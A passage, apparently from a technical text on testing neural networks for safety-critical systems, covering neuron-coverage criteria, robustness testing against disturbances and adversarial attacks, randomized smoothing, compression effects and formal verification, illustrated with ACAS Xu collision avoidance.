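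| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations (0.7 or more) | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Variety of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Neuron coverage can rise while the variety of a network's answers falls. In one experiment, the team took 30 images of each digit and altered them to activate more neurons. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but 45% of the network's answers were now "8". Images of eights activate more of this network's neurons than other digits do, so making every image look more like an eight was an easy way to raise coverage.

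The negative correlations with errors are weaker evidence than they look. The added term competes with the search for errors, and the average share of images that caused errors fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. Some of that decline may come from this particular method of raising coverage. Many of the correlations were also too weak to be statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless.

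Yan and colleagues tested whether networks become more robust when developers retrain them on data with higher coverage. They used eight networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers, and enlarged the training data in ten steps of 250 images. Coverage rose as they added images, but robustness sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Most correlations between the coverage criteria and the robustness measures were weak, between -0.4 and 0.4.

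Chen and colleagues avoided the flaw in the early comparisons by keeping the size of the test sets fixed. For nine combinations of dataset and network, including a speech recogniser, they randomly mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs into sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. The five criteria based on individual neurons generally had no moderate or strong positive correlation with the share of errors, but likelihood-based surprise coverage had one for more than half of the combinations. It is therefore the most promising of these measures, although its results varied between networks and Chen and colleagues found no guidance for setting its limits.

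*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies published up to April 2025. It describes the link between coverage and errors as an assumption behind the method, and lists the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

### Neural Coverage and language models

Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons:

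NLC of the layer = (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons) / m²

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's total coverage is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold, and its developers reported that it outperformed earlier criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the figure, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 come first. In experiments, changing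 the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage works better on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested several kinds of coverage criteria, including NLC, on five transformers and four language tasks. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Most of the increase therefore came from the inputs being new, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with photographs.

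### Guiding test generation and revealing gaps

Yan and colleagues found that DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, caused errors less often than projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignores coverage, on seven of the eight networks. This weakens the argument, open to supporters of these criteria, that coverage may still be a useful guide for generating tests even if it doesn't measure their quality. PGD uses the network's gradients to find harmful changes. Each method generated 1,000 images per network. PGD caused errors with at least 99.8% of its images on seven networks and 88.7% on the other, while DeepHunter's rates ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter also changed the images far more.

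DeepHunter finds a different kind of error because it also blurs, rotates and brightens images. On the three house-number networks, retraining with coverage-guided images improved accuracy on such images by 5 to 7 percentage points, while retraining with PGD images reduced it by about 5 points. However, Yan and colleagues did not test the same image changes without coverage guidance, so the benefit may come entirely from the changes. Ren and colleagues did measure the effect of adding guidance for language models, and found a small increase in the number of adversarial examples (4.56% according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction).

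There is better evidence that coverage can reveal a lack of diversity. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked input diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* also uses coverage to assess diversity, but counts only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions.

Low coverage can point to missing tests. In the two-neuron network, if all the tests use positive inputs, h2 never activates, and coverage stays at 50% until someone adds a negative input. Similarly, almost a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed off for all 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues suggest that the simulated runway images may not exercise the network's full range. However, some of those neurons may never activate for any realistic image, so low coverage is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that tests are missing.

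### Two alternatives

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults deliberately introduced into a network. Engineers make altered copies, called mutants, for example by changing a weight, removing a neuron or retraining on partly mislabelled data. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect. Changing a weight takes little computation, but altering the training data requires a new training run, and often several, because two runs on the same data can produce different networks.

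In the two-neuron network, increasing the size of any one of the four weights by 10% makes the output 1.1 for one of the test inputs, 1 or −1. The two tests therefore detect all four mutants, for a score of 100%, but still miss the fault at 3. A mutant with an extra neuron, ReLU(x − 2), would survive because only an input above 2 can detect it, and such an input also exposes the original fault. Mutation testing is therefore better than neuron coverage at checking whether the pass criteria can detect wrong outputs, but its score depends on which mutants the engineers create.

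The other approach measures the inputs instead of the network. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which uses a variational autoencoder. This is a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The method counts the combinations of those numbers that the tests include, as combinatorial testing does with the factors of the cut-in scenarios. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

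A measure of the inputs also stays valid when developers retrain the network under test, but they have to recalculate neuron coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) recommends using both kinds of measure. But an autoencoder learns only from the images it receives. If none of them shows a vehicle with an overhanging ladder, the tests can cover every combination without including such a vehicle. Mutation testing is better for judging how well tests detect faults, and input coverage is better for finding missing types of image.

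### Reading a neuron-coverage figure

Neuron coverage of 98% means that 98% of the counted neurons exceeded the threshold in at least one test. It does not show whether the network answered correctly in those tests, whether it will handle other inputs correctly, or how often it will fail. It is also of little use for comparing two networks or test sets of different sizes.

The reviewer should ask for the threshold, the scaling, the layers included, the number of tests and the pass rate. It also helps to compare the reported coverage with that of an equally large random sample of ordinary images. If the random sample scores just as high, the reported coverage is no evidence that the team chose its tests well.

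The most useful part of the coverage report is the list of neurons that the tests never activated. If the training images don't activate a neuron either, it may simply be inactive. If they do, the team should look at the images that activate it most strongly. If these mostly show pedestrians at dusk, and dusk is part of the operational design domain, the team should add real dusk images and check whether the detector finds the people in them. The team should not generate images just to activate the remaining neurons, because that can raise the coverage figure without making the tests more varied, as it did with the digit 8.

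## Testing robustness to disturbed inputs

A component is robust to a disturbance if it still meets its requirements when the disturbance is present. Testers can add noise, rain or dirt to real images to reproduce disturbances the component will face in service. This is more useful than altering images just to activate neurons, because those images may look like nothing a camera records. Testers can measure performance as a disturbance gets stronger, search for the most harmful small change, or estimate the share of random disturbances that cause an error.

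### Choosing disturbances and setting pass marks

Engineers can find the relevant disturbances by following the light from the scene to the network. Rain, fog and glare affect the light before it reaches the lens. Dirt, water drops, poor focus and knocks that tilt the camera affect it at the lens. The sensor adds noise and blurs anything that moves during the exposure, and compression then degrades the finished image. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) applied 23 disturbances from along this path and from the scene itself to 26 crowd-counting networks. Blurring the distant part of the scene raised the counting error by 99% on average, overexposure by 86%, and cast shadows by only 12%. This ranking depends on how strong they made each disturbance.

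Severity should be given in physical units where possible, so engineers can compare it with the ranges in the ODD. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test tool for programs that track a camera's position from its images, sets rain in millimetres per hour and calculates motion blur from speed and exposure time. At 50 km/h, the city car moves 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears an object 10 metres away and 300 pixels from the image centre over about 4 pixels. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead blurs the whole image horizontally over 15 to 34 pixels. Forward motion alone would smear that object over 15 pixels only with an exposure of about 34 milliseconds, so a network could fail this test and still work correctly with the blur that occurs in use.

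Plotting a network's performance against numbered disturbance levels can be misleading when the levels are unevenly spaced. *RESBev* (2026) darkens images at three levels by multiplying their brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3. Levels 2 and 3 are almost the same, so the curve would flatten between them for almost any network.

The city car's severity scales could look like this, with illustrative values:

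| Disturbance | Severity scale | Must still work at | Must fall back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | standard deviation, in brightness levels from 0 to 255 | 10 | 55 |
| Motion blur | exposure time at 50 km/h | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Glare | angle between the sun and the camera's axis | 15° | 3° |
| Rain | millimetres per hour | 0 | 3 |
| Dirt or drops on the lens | share of the lens covered | 3% | 15% |
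| Lens shift | tilt | 0.1° | 1° |
| Compression | JPEG quality, from 100 down | 80 | 20 |
| Deliberate manipulation | largest change to any pixel | 2 levels | no requirement |

Tests in the third column use the car's usual pass mark, which is to confirm 999 of 1,000 pedestrians within 650 milliseconds. Tests in the fourth require a runtime monitor, a check that runs beside the network, to recognise that the image is unusable. Rain is in the fourth column because the ODD allows only dry roads. Drops on the lens are in both columns because they can remain after a shower or come from the washer.

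If the camera tilts, the network may still detect a pedestrian, but the distance estimate can be badly wrong. If the car estimates distance from where the pedestrian's feet meet a flat road, a 1° downward tilt in a camera 1.3 metres high makes a pedestrian 30 metres away appear to be 50 metres away. Testers also have to correct the labels when a disturbance moves or hides objects, as Hasan and Peng did for seven of their 23 disturbances.

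### Plotting performance against severity

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made corruption testing a standard method with ImageNet-C, a collection of disturbed photographs. Testers measure the network's error rate on clean images, then plot how it changes as they increase the severity of one disturbance. The relevant result for a requirement is the severity at which the error rate crosses the pass mark.

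Benchmarks usually reduce the curve to one number. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error as:

CE = (sum of the network's error rates at five severities) / (same sum for a reference network)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error (CE) over 15 disturbances. It is convenient for ranking networks but hides how the error rate changes with severity. A network with error rates of 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 46% at the five severity levels gets the same CE as one with 10% at every level. The first might be acceptable in a car that switches to a fallback mode before the disturbance reaches level 5. The paper also rules out training on the test disturbances, since a network can learn those without becoming robust to others.

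For a camera in a vehicle, the disturbance also has to persist realistically from one image to the next. Dirt stays in the same place, so SLAM Adversarial Lab keeps its pattern fixed. Drawing a new pattern for each image would scatter the misses, and the city car can tolerate scattered misses but not several in a row.

### Searching for the worst input

Attack-based testing looks for the most harmful change within a distance limit. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as:

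xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and L is the network's error relative to the correct answer. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the error. The attack moves every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the error. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the limit to the nearest permitted value. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Testers repeat the attack from several random starting points within the limit.

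Such small changes can do harm because they all push the output in the same direction. In a simple network that sums 360,960 pixels with weights of equal size, the worst change of 8 levels per pixel shifts the total about 600 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Most of the effects of a random change cancel out, so the ratio is about the square root of the number of pixels. A network can therefore handle heavy random noise and still fail under a much weaker attack.

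An attack can prove that the network fails on some input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search follows the local slope and can stop at a point that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final errors were similar. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst error that slope-following methods can find, but they acknowledge that rare, much worse points could still exist. If an attack fools the network on 30 of 100 images, at most 70% of the images are robust to changes of that size. Only a proof of local robustness, which covers every input within the limit, can establish a minimum percentage.

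A weak attack can also make one network look far safer than another. In *David and Goliath* (2024), an image classifier with 8-bit numbers kept 82.3% accuracy under one attack, while its full-precision version fell to 6.1%. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) used a different attack on the same type of network, and accuracy fell to 38.0% for the 8-bit version and 40.2% for the full-precision one. They attribute the earlier difference to rounding. In an 8-bit network, a small change to the input often leaves the output the same, which gives many attacks no gradient to follow. The second attack also made larger changes, about 3% of the brightness range instead of 1%, which may explain part of the 8-bit network's lower accuracy.

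Some checks can expose a weak attack. If the tester removes the limit, the attack should succeed on practically every image. Random noise within the limit should not cause errors that the attack missed. If doubling the number of steps still finds many new errors, the search was too short. (Attackers can also craft inputs that slow the system down, which accuracy tests would miss.)

### Estimating the share of disturbed inputs that fail

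Statistical robustness is based on the probability of failure rather than the worst case. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) measures robustness by the share of disturbed inputs that violate a property, given a stated distribution of disturbances. The tester draws n disturbances at random, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on that share. If none of 1,000 noisy copies of an image fails, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule as for encounters. With 10 failures, the estimate is 1% and the upper limit is about 1.7%.

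These runs are independent, but they all use the same image. To estimate how often drops on the lens make the city car fail, the team should sample a new pattern of drops for each of 3,000 different encounters.

Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting for very rare failures. The tester finds how close the worst tenth of the random inputs come to an error, generates new inputs that come at least that close, and repeats. Six rounds that each keep the worst tenth reach a probability of one in a million, with thousands of runs per round instead of 100 million in total. However, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against this technique because it appeared to lack a formal confidence guarantee.

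*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that when nobody is attacking the system, the share of disturbed inputs that cause failures is a more practical measure than the worst case. This is a good argument for disturbances like rain, which occur regardless of the network's weak points, but it fails for deliberate manipulation because an attacker can choose a harmful change even if only one in a billion is harmful.

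### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against the worst change. Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier around an existing one. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

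R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network that decides between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the formula for R becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and 930 of 1,000 noisy copies give "pedestrian", p_A is at least 0.915 with 95% confidence, and R is 0.25 × 1.37, or 0.34.

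The guarantee is probabilistic because the noisy runs only estimate p_A. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not hold if a team calculates R in the laboratory and then installs the original network without smoothing. Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of undisturbed images. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

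### Fitting the noisy runs into the deadline

If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take 5 seconds, which is 50 times the city car's limit of 100 milliseconds per image. The car travels 69 metres in those 5 seconds. Only 20 runs fit into 100 milliseconds, even if preparation and post-processing take no time. If all 20 agree, R is 0.27 with 95% confidence. This confidence level allows a 5% error rate, which at ten images a second could mean a wrong guarantee every two seconds. Raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces R to 0.14.

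Batching runs several copies of the input through the network at once. If a batch of 50 takes 60 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), 1,000 copies take 1.2 seconds, which is still 12 times the limit. Batching also multiplies the memory needed for intermediate results, so the layer in the earlier example that needs 13 megabytes would need 650 megabytes for a batch of 50.

Other variants reduce the number of runs. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer runs on easy images, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Both reduce the average time but not necessarily the longest time, which is what a deadline limits. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with calculation and report needing almost ten times less computation.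 But they put the usual number of runs in the tens of thousands, and a tenth of 10,000 runs is still 1,000. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also proposes a guarantee that needs much less computation but holds only on average over many inputs, so it can be wrong for a particular image.

For now, smoothing suits tasks that can wait several seconds, such as checking a stored medical image, better than emergency braking.

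### Whether compression makes a network less robust

Developers often compress a network to fit it onto the target hardware by quantizing it, removing weights (pruning) or making weights share values. Recent studies disagree about how compression affects robustness. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) found that it can harm robustness considerably, while *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) found that it often helps. Hasan and Peng found no consistent direction, and *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) found that the effect depends on the disturbance.

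| Study | Networks | Compression | Result on disturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues | DeiT-S image classifier | 4-bit weights | accuracy up to 5.6 points lower |
| Da Silva and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNetV2 | 15 combinations of methods | 31 of 45 versions no worse than the original on CIFAR-10 |
| Hasan and Peng | 26 crowd counters | 8-bit | relative loss smaller in 60 comparisons, larger in 44 |
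| Karimov and colleagues | five sizes of YOLO12 detector | 8-bit | larger relative loss under noise, mixed under blur |

Extra training explains part of the disagreement. Da Silva and colleagues retrained many of their networks during compression. Their most robust version of ResNet-50 made about 23% fewer errors than the original on disturbed images. But its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 88% to 92.7%, so the benefit may come from the training. Simply converting the three networks to 8-bit integers increased their errors on the harder CIFAR-100 images.

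The degree of compression matters too. With 4-bit weights, DeiT-S lost only 0.9 points on clean images, but its accuracy on images with very low contrast fell from 39.5% to 33.8%, the largest loss among the hardest disturbances. The loss was smaller at lower severities. A test on clean images would have missed most of this damage. ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 points under one type of noise, but its file shrank by just 7%, so most of that network was probably not compressed.

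Comparing relative losses can also make the worse network look more robust. Under blur, the small YOLO12 detector lost 12.4% of its detection score at full precision and 11.5% with 8-bit numbers. But the 8-bit version started at 41.1 instead of 47.6, so it ended at 36.4, compared with 41.7 for the full-precision version. A pass mark applies to the final score, and by that measure the 8-bit detector is less robust.

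Attacks provide little evidence about whether compressing a network affects its robustness. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked networks that classify brain signals, and accuracy fell to between 22% and 24% with or without compression. Guessing among the four classes would score 25%, so the attack was too strong to reveal a difference.

There is also little evidence from embedded computers. Hasan and Peng measured speed and energy on a Jetson Orin NX but accuracy on a server, and Karimov and colleagues used a desktop graphics card. Mishra and colleagues did test their sign recogniser on its Jetson computer, and report a detection score of 56.6 on unlit rural roads. They noticed that missed signs reduce the computing load, so a system can appear faster in bad conditions because it is missing signs. A team should therefore run its disturbance tests on the compressed network and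 record accuracy and time together.

### Whether pixel limits resemble real disturbances

Many engineers object that a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel has little to do with what happens to a camera. Even the mildest glare allowed by the formula in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* adds more than 8 levels to every unsaturated pixel within 395 pixels of its centre, which is over half the width of SMIRK's images. The smoothing radius of 0.34, spread evenly over one of those images, allows a change of only about 0.15 of a brightness level per pixel. A sticker on a road sign also exceeds both limits, because it changes a few pixels completely.

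Search and statistical testing can both limit physical quantities instead of pixels. The glare formula has only four parameters: two for position, one for size and one for strength. A search can look for the worst sun position within the operational design domain (ODD), and a statistical test can sample positions as often as they occur on real roads.

The results depend on how realistically the disturbances are modelled. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) adds rain and darkness to values proportional to the light, before converting them to ordinary image brightness, and makes drops on the lens distort the image behind them instead of covering it with grey spots. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) disturbs the sensor's raw data, because the camera's own processing changes noise before the network receives the image. Such models still simplify real conditions; for example, the motion blur in SLAM Adversarial Lab assumes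 that the camera moves straight ahead through a static scene, so it omits the blur of a running pedestrian. Hasan and Peng warn that their rankings may not hold for real bad weather, and they did not test combinations such as darkness with motion blur.

A team can check its simulation of water drops by mounting two cameras side by side, spraying one lens with water, and comparing the misses with those from simulated drops. If the real drops cause twice as many misses, the simulated severity scale is too mild.

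Limits on how much each pixel can change are still appropriate where an attacker can alter the image data directly. It is also much easier to prove something about every image within those limits than about every possible pattern of raindrops.

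## Proving properties of a network

A proof covers every input in a stated region, so it can rule out errors that an attack might miss. It also holds with certainty, unlike the guarantee from randomised smoothing. For small networks, a program can often find a proof in seconds. Finding one for a larger region or a deeper network can take far longer, and for a camera image it is hard even to define what the program should prove.

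### Input regions and output conditions

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It holds if every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. For example, a local robustness property for a pedestrian classifier could cover every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2 brightness levels per pixel, and require "pedestrian" to score higher than "no pedestrian" on all of them. For a controller, the region is usually a set of ranges for physical quantities such as speed and distance.

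A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a property. It either finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition, or shows that there isn't one. A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 is enough to show how:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Three upper limits for the same output

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest values of each number. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This limit is correct but too high to prove the requirement. The two units cannot both output 2 at once, because the first does so only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for their shared inputs.

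Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. For a total z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never lies above the straight line (z + 2)/2, which joins the ends of its graph. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives:

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, and the limit drops to 3. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which calculates each layer's limits from those of the layer before. They are fast because they go through the network only once or a few times, but the limit of 3 is still above 2.5.

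Splitting on whether each unit is on or off removes the approximation, because within each case the network is a linear formula:

| First unit | Second unit | y | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The exact maximum is 2, so the requirement holds. But a network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 cases. Branch and bound avoids most of them by calculating an upper bound after each split and splitting further only where the bound is too high. In this example, if the first unit is off, linear relaxation already gives y ≤ 2, so that half needs no more splits. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, and a second split is needed to prove the requirement. The method ends with three cases instead of four, and the saving can be very large in larger networks.

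A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x2 into slices of width w, interval arithmetic alone gives a limit of 2 + w, so slices narrower than 0.5 are enough here. This works well with a handful of inputs. Five inputs with ten slices each give 100,000 boxes to check. An image with 150,528 inputs gives far too many, even with two slices per input.

### Soundness, completeness and general-purpose solvers

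A sound verifier never declares a false property proven. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound because their limits are never below the true maximum. A complete verifier settles every property it accepts, given enough time. The two bounding methods are incomplete, since they can't decide whether y stays below 2.5, while branch and bound on the units is complete for ReLU networks. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and reporting the highest output would be unsound, even though it would probably come close to the right answer here. (Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, and rounding on a real processor can invalidate them.)

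Engineers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) describes each unit with inequalities and a variable d, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's total is a and its output r, the inequalities for the example are:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ a,  r ≤ 2d,  r ≤ a + 2(1 − d)

The inequalities force r to equal a when d = 1 and to be zero when d = 0. If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two inequalities gives r ≤ (a + 2)/2, the same line as in linear relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the limit of 3 and reaches 2 by fixing each d at 0 or 1.

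Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. To check the requirement, an engineer uses the solver to search for inputs that make y greater than 2.5. The solver returns either an example or a proof that none exists. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, first lets each unit's output differ from the value its total implies. For example, it might start with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes both totals 1, but set both outputs to 1.3. It then tries to repair the mismatch, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repairs keep failing.

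Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units. The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If a, b and c are 0 for false and 1 for true, a unit that computes ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the statement "a or not b or c" is false, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per statement, plus a few units that rule out values between 0 and 1, can output zero only if all the statements can be true together. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists have tried to do for decades.

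Even so, not every large problem is hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 puzzles of this kind, with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### A collision-avoidance table that did not fit

The best-known use of these methods is on ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It began as a table of calculated scores for each possible advisory in each situation, from which the system looked up the best advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers reduced them by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table still took up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

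Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes the distance, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and has 300 units and about 13,300 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the reduced table. But the networks only approximate the table, and an error could turn an aircraft toward the intruder.

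Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. They proved many of them, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on a few. The checks took anywhere from seconds to days. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47.

A property's wording can make it sound much broader than it is. One of the ten is the earlier rule about an intruder directly ahead and approaching. In the formal version, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4° of straight ahead, and the two aircraft fly at least 980 and 960 feet per second on almost exactly opposite headings. They close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so the proof covers only situations less than a second before they meet. It does not cover an intruder that is directly ahead and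 approaching but still five seconds away.

The verifier also works with rescaled inputs instead of feet. Preparation code converts 1,500 feet, for example, to about −0.30. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the problem's quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. If the rescaling were wrong, the proof would still hold for the network but would not apply to the aircraft.

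### Encounters that end in a collision

All ten properties concern a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and so the next input to the networks. Closed-loop verification includes this feedback. The usual method, reachability analysis, works forward in time:

1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds.
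2. Use bound propagation to find every advisory the networks could give for that set.
3. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach in the next second by following those advisories.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check at each step that it contains no collision.

Each round overestimates the set slightly. After a minute of flight, it can be so large that it includes collisions that could never happen.

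In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They rounded the aircraft's position and heading to a grid so that they could run the networks on each grid point, then checked which earlier situations could lead to a collision if the aircraft followed the networks' advice. Where they could not rule out a collision, they made the grid finer, until they found encounters in which the networks' advice led to a collision even without rounding. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead.

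In one encounter in the paper, the intruder is almost directly behind, 4,208 feet away and on nearly the same heading. The networks advise a gentle right turn for nine seconds, then a sharper one. After eleven seconds, the distance is down to 1,787 feet and shrinking by 274 feet per second, and the aircraft are five seconds from reaching the same altitude. At that rate they would then be about 420 feet apart. Aviation counts a horizontal distance under 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if the altitudes are also close. The property about an intruder straight ahead never applies, because this intruder comes from behind.

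The result applies to networks for an early prototype, and other networks have done better. Christensen and colleagues report that in 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop avoidance properties for two simplified systems of the same kind.

Proving a property of a component may not be enough to protect the system. Suppose engineers prove that the city car's braking network always commands full braking when a stationary obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so if the network commands braking only when the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car hits it at 26 km/h even though the property holds. A network may also violate a property without causing harm, for example by giving one wrong command and correcting it a tenth of a second later. Engineers should therefore derive a component's properties from the motion of the whole vehicle, as they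 did with the time budget, and check that the properties together are enough to prevent the hazard.

### Storing the exceptions in a table

In collision avoidance, unlike in most uses of neural networks, the original table gives the right answer for every input on its grid. A Safety Net uses these answers to correct the network's errors. The developers run the network on every grid point and store each point where its advisory differs from the table's. In flight, the system searches these exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

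Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early prototypes. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and VCAS vertical ones.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
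| Mean time per advisory, desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

HCAS has about 7,500 exceptions among 2.15 million grid points. With a worse network, the system would be just as correct on the grid but would need a larger table of exceptions. Both systems would fit into 512 megabytes, and the researchers estimate that a more compact file format would shrink VCAS to about 20 megabytes.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original table-based system interpolates between neighbouring points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, 9° apart, so at a distance of 20,000 feet rounding can shift the intruder almost 1,600 feet to one side. A 2021 Safety Net by Damour and colleagues instead used verifiers to prove agreement over 304,000 continuous boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and one time value. If following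 the table leads to a collision in some encounter, a Safety Net that copies the table exactly leads to the same collision.

The timings come from a workstation with a fast desktop processor, not from avionics. They are averages, so they don't show how long the slowest search of the exception table takes. The system needs only one advisory per second, and one second is about 50,000 times the average time for HCAS, so a slower computer may well be sufficient, but nobody has yet measured this. The full ACAS Xu would also be much larger. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and the researchers estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

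### The tools in 2026

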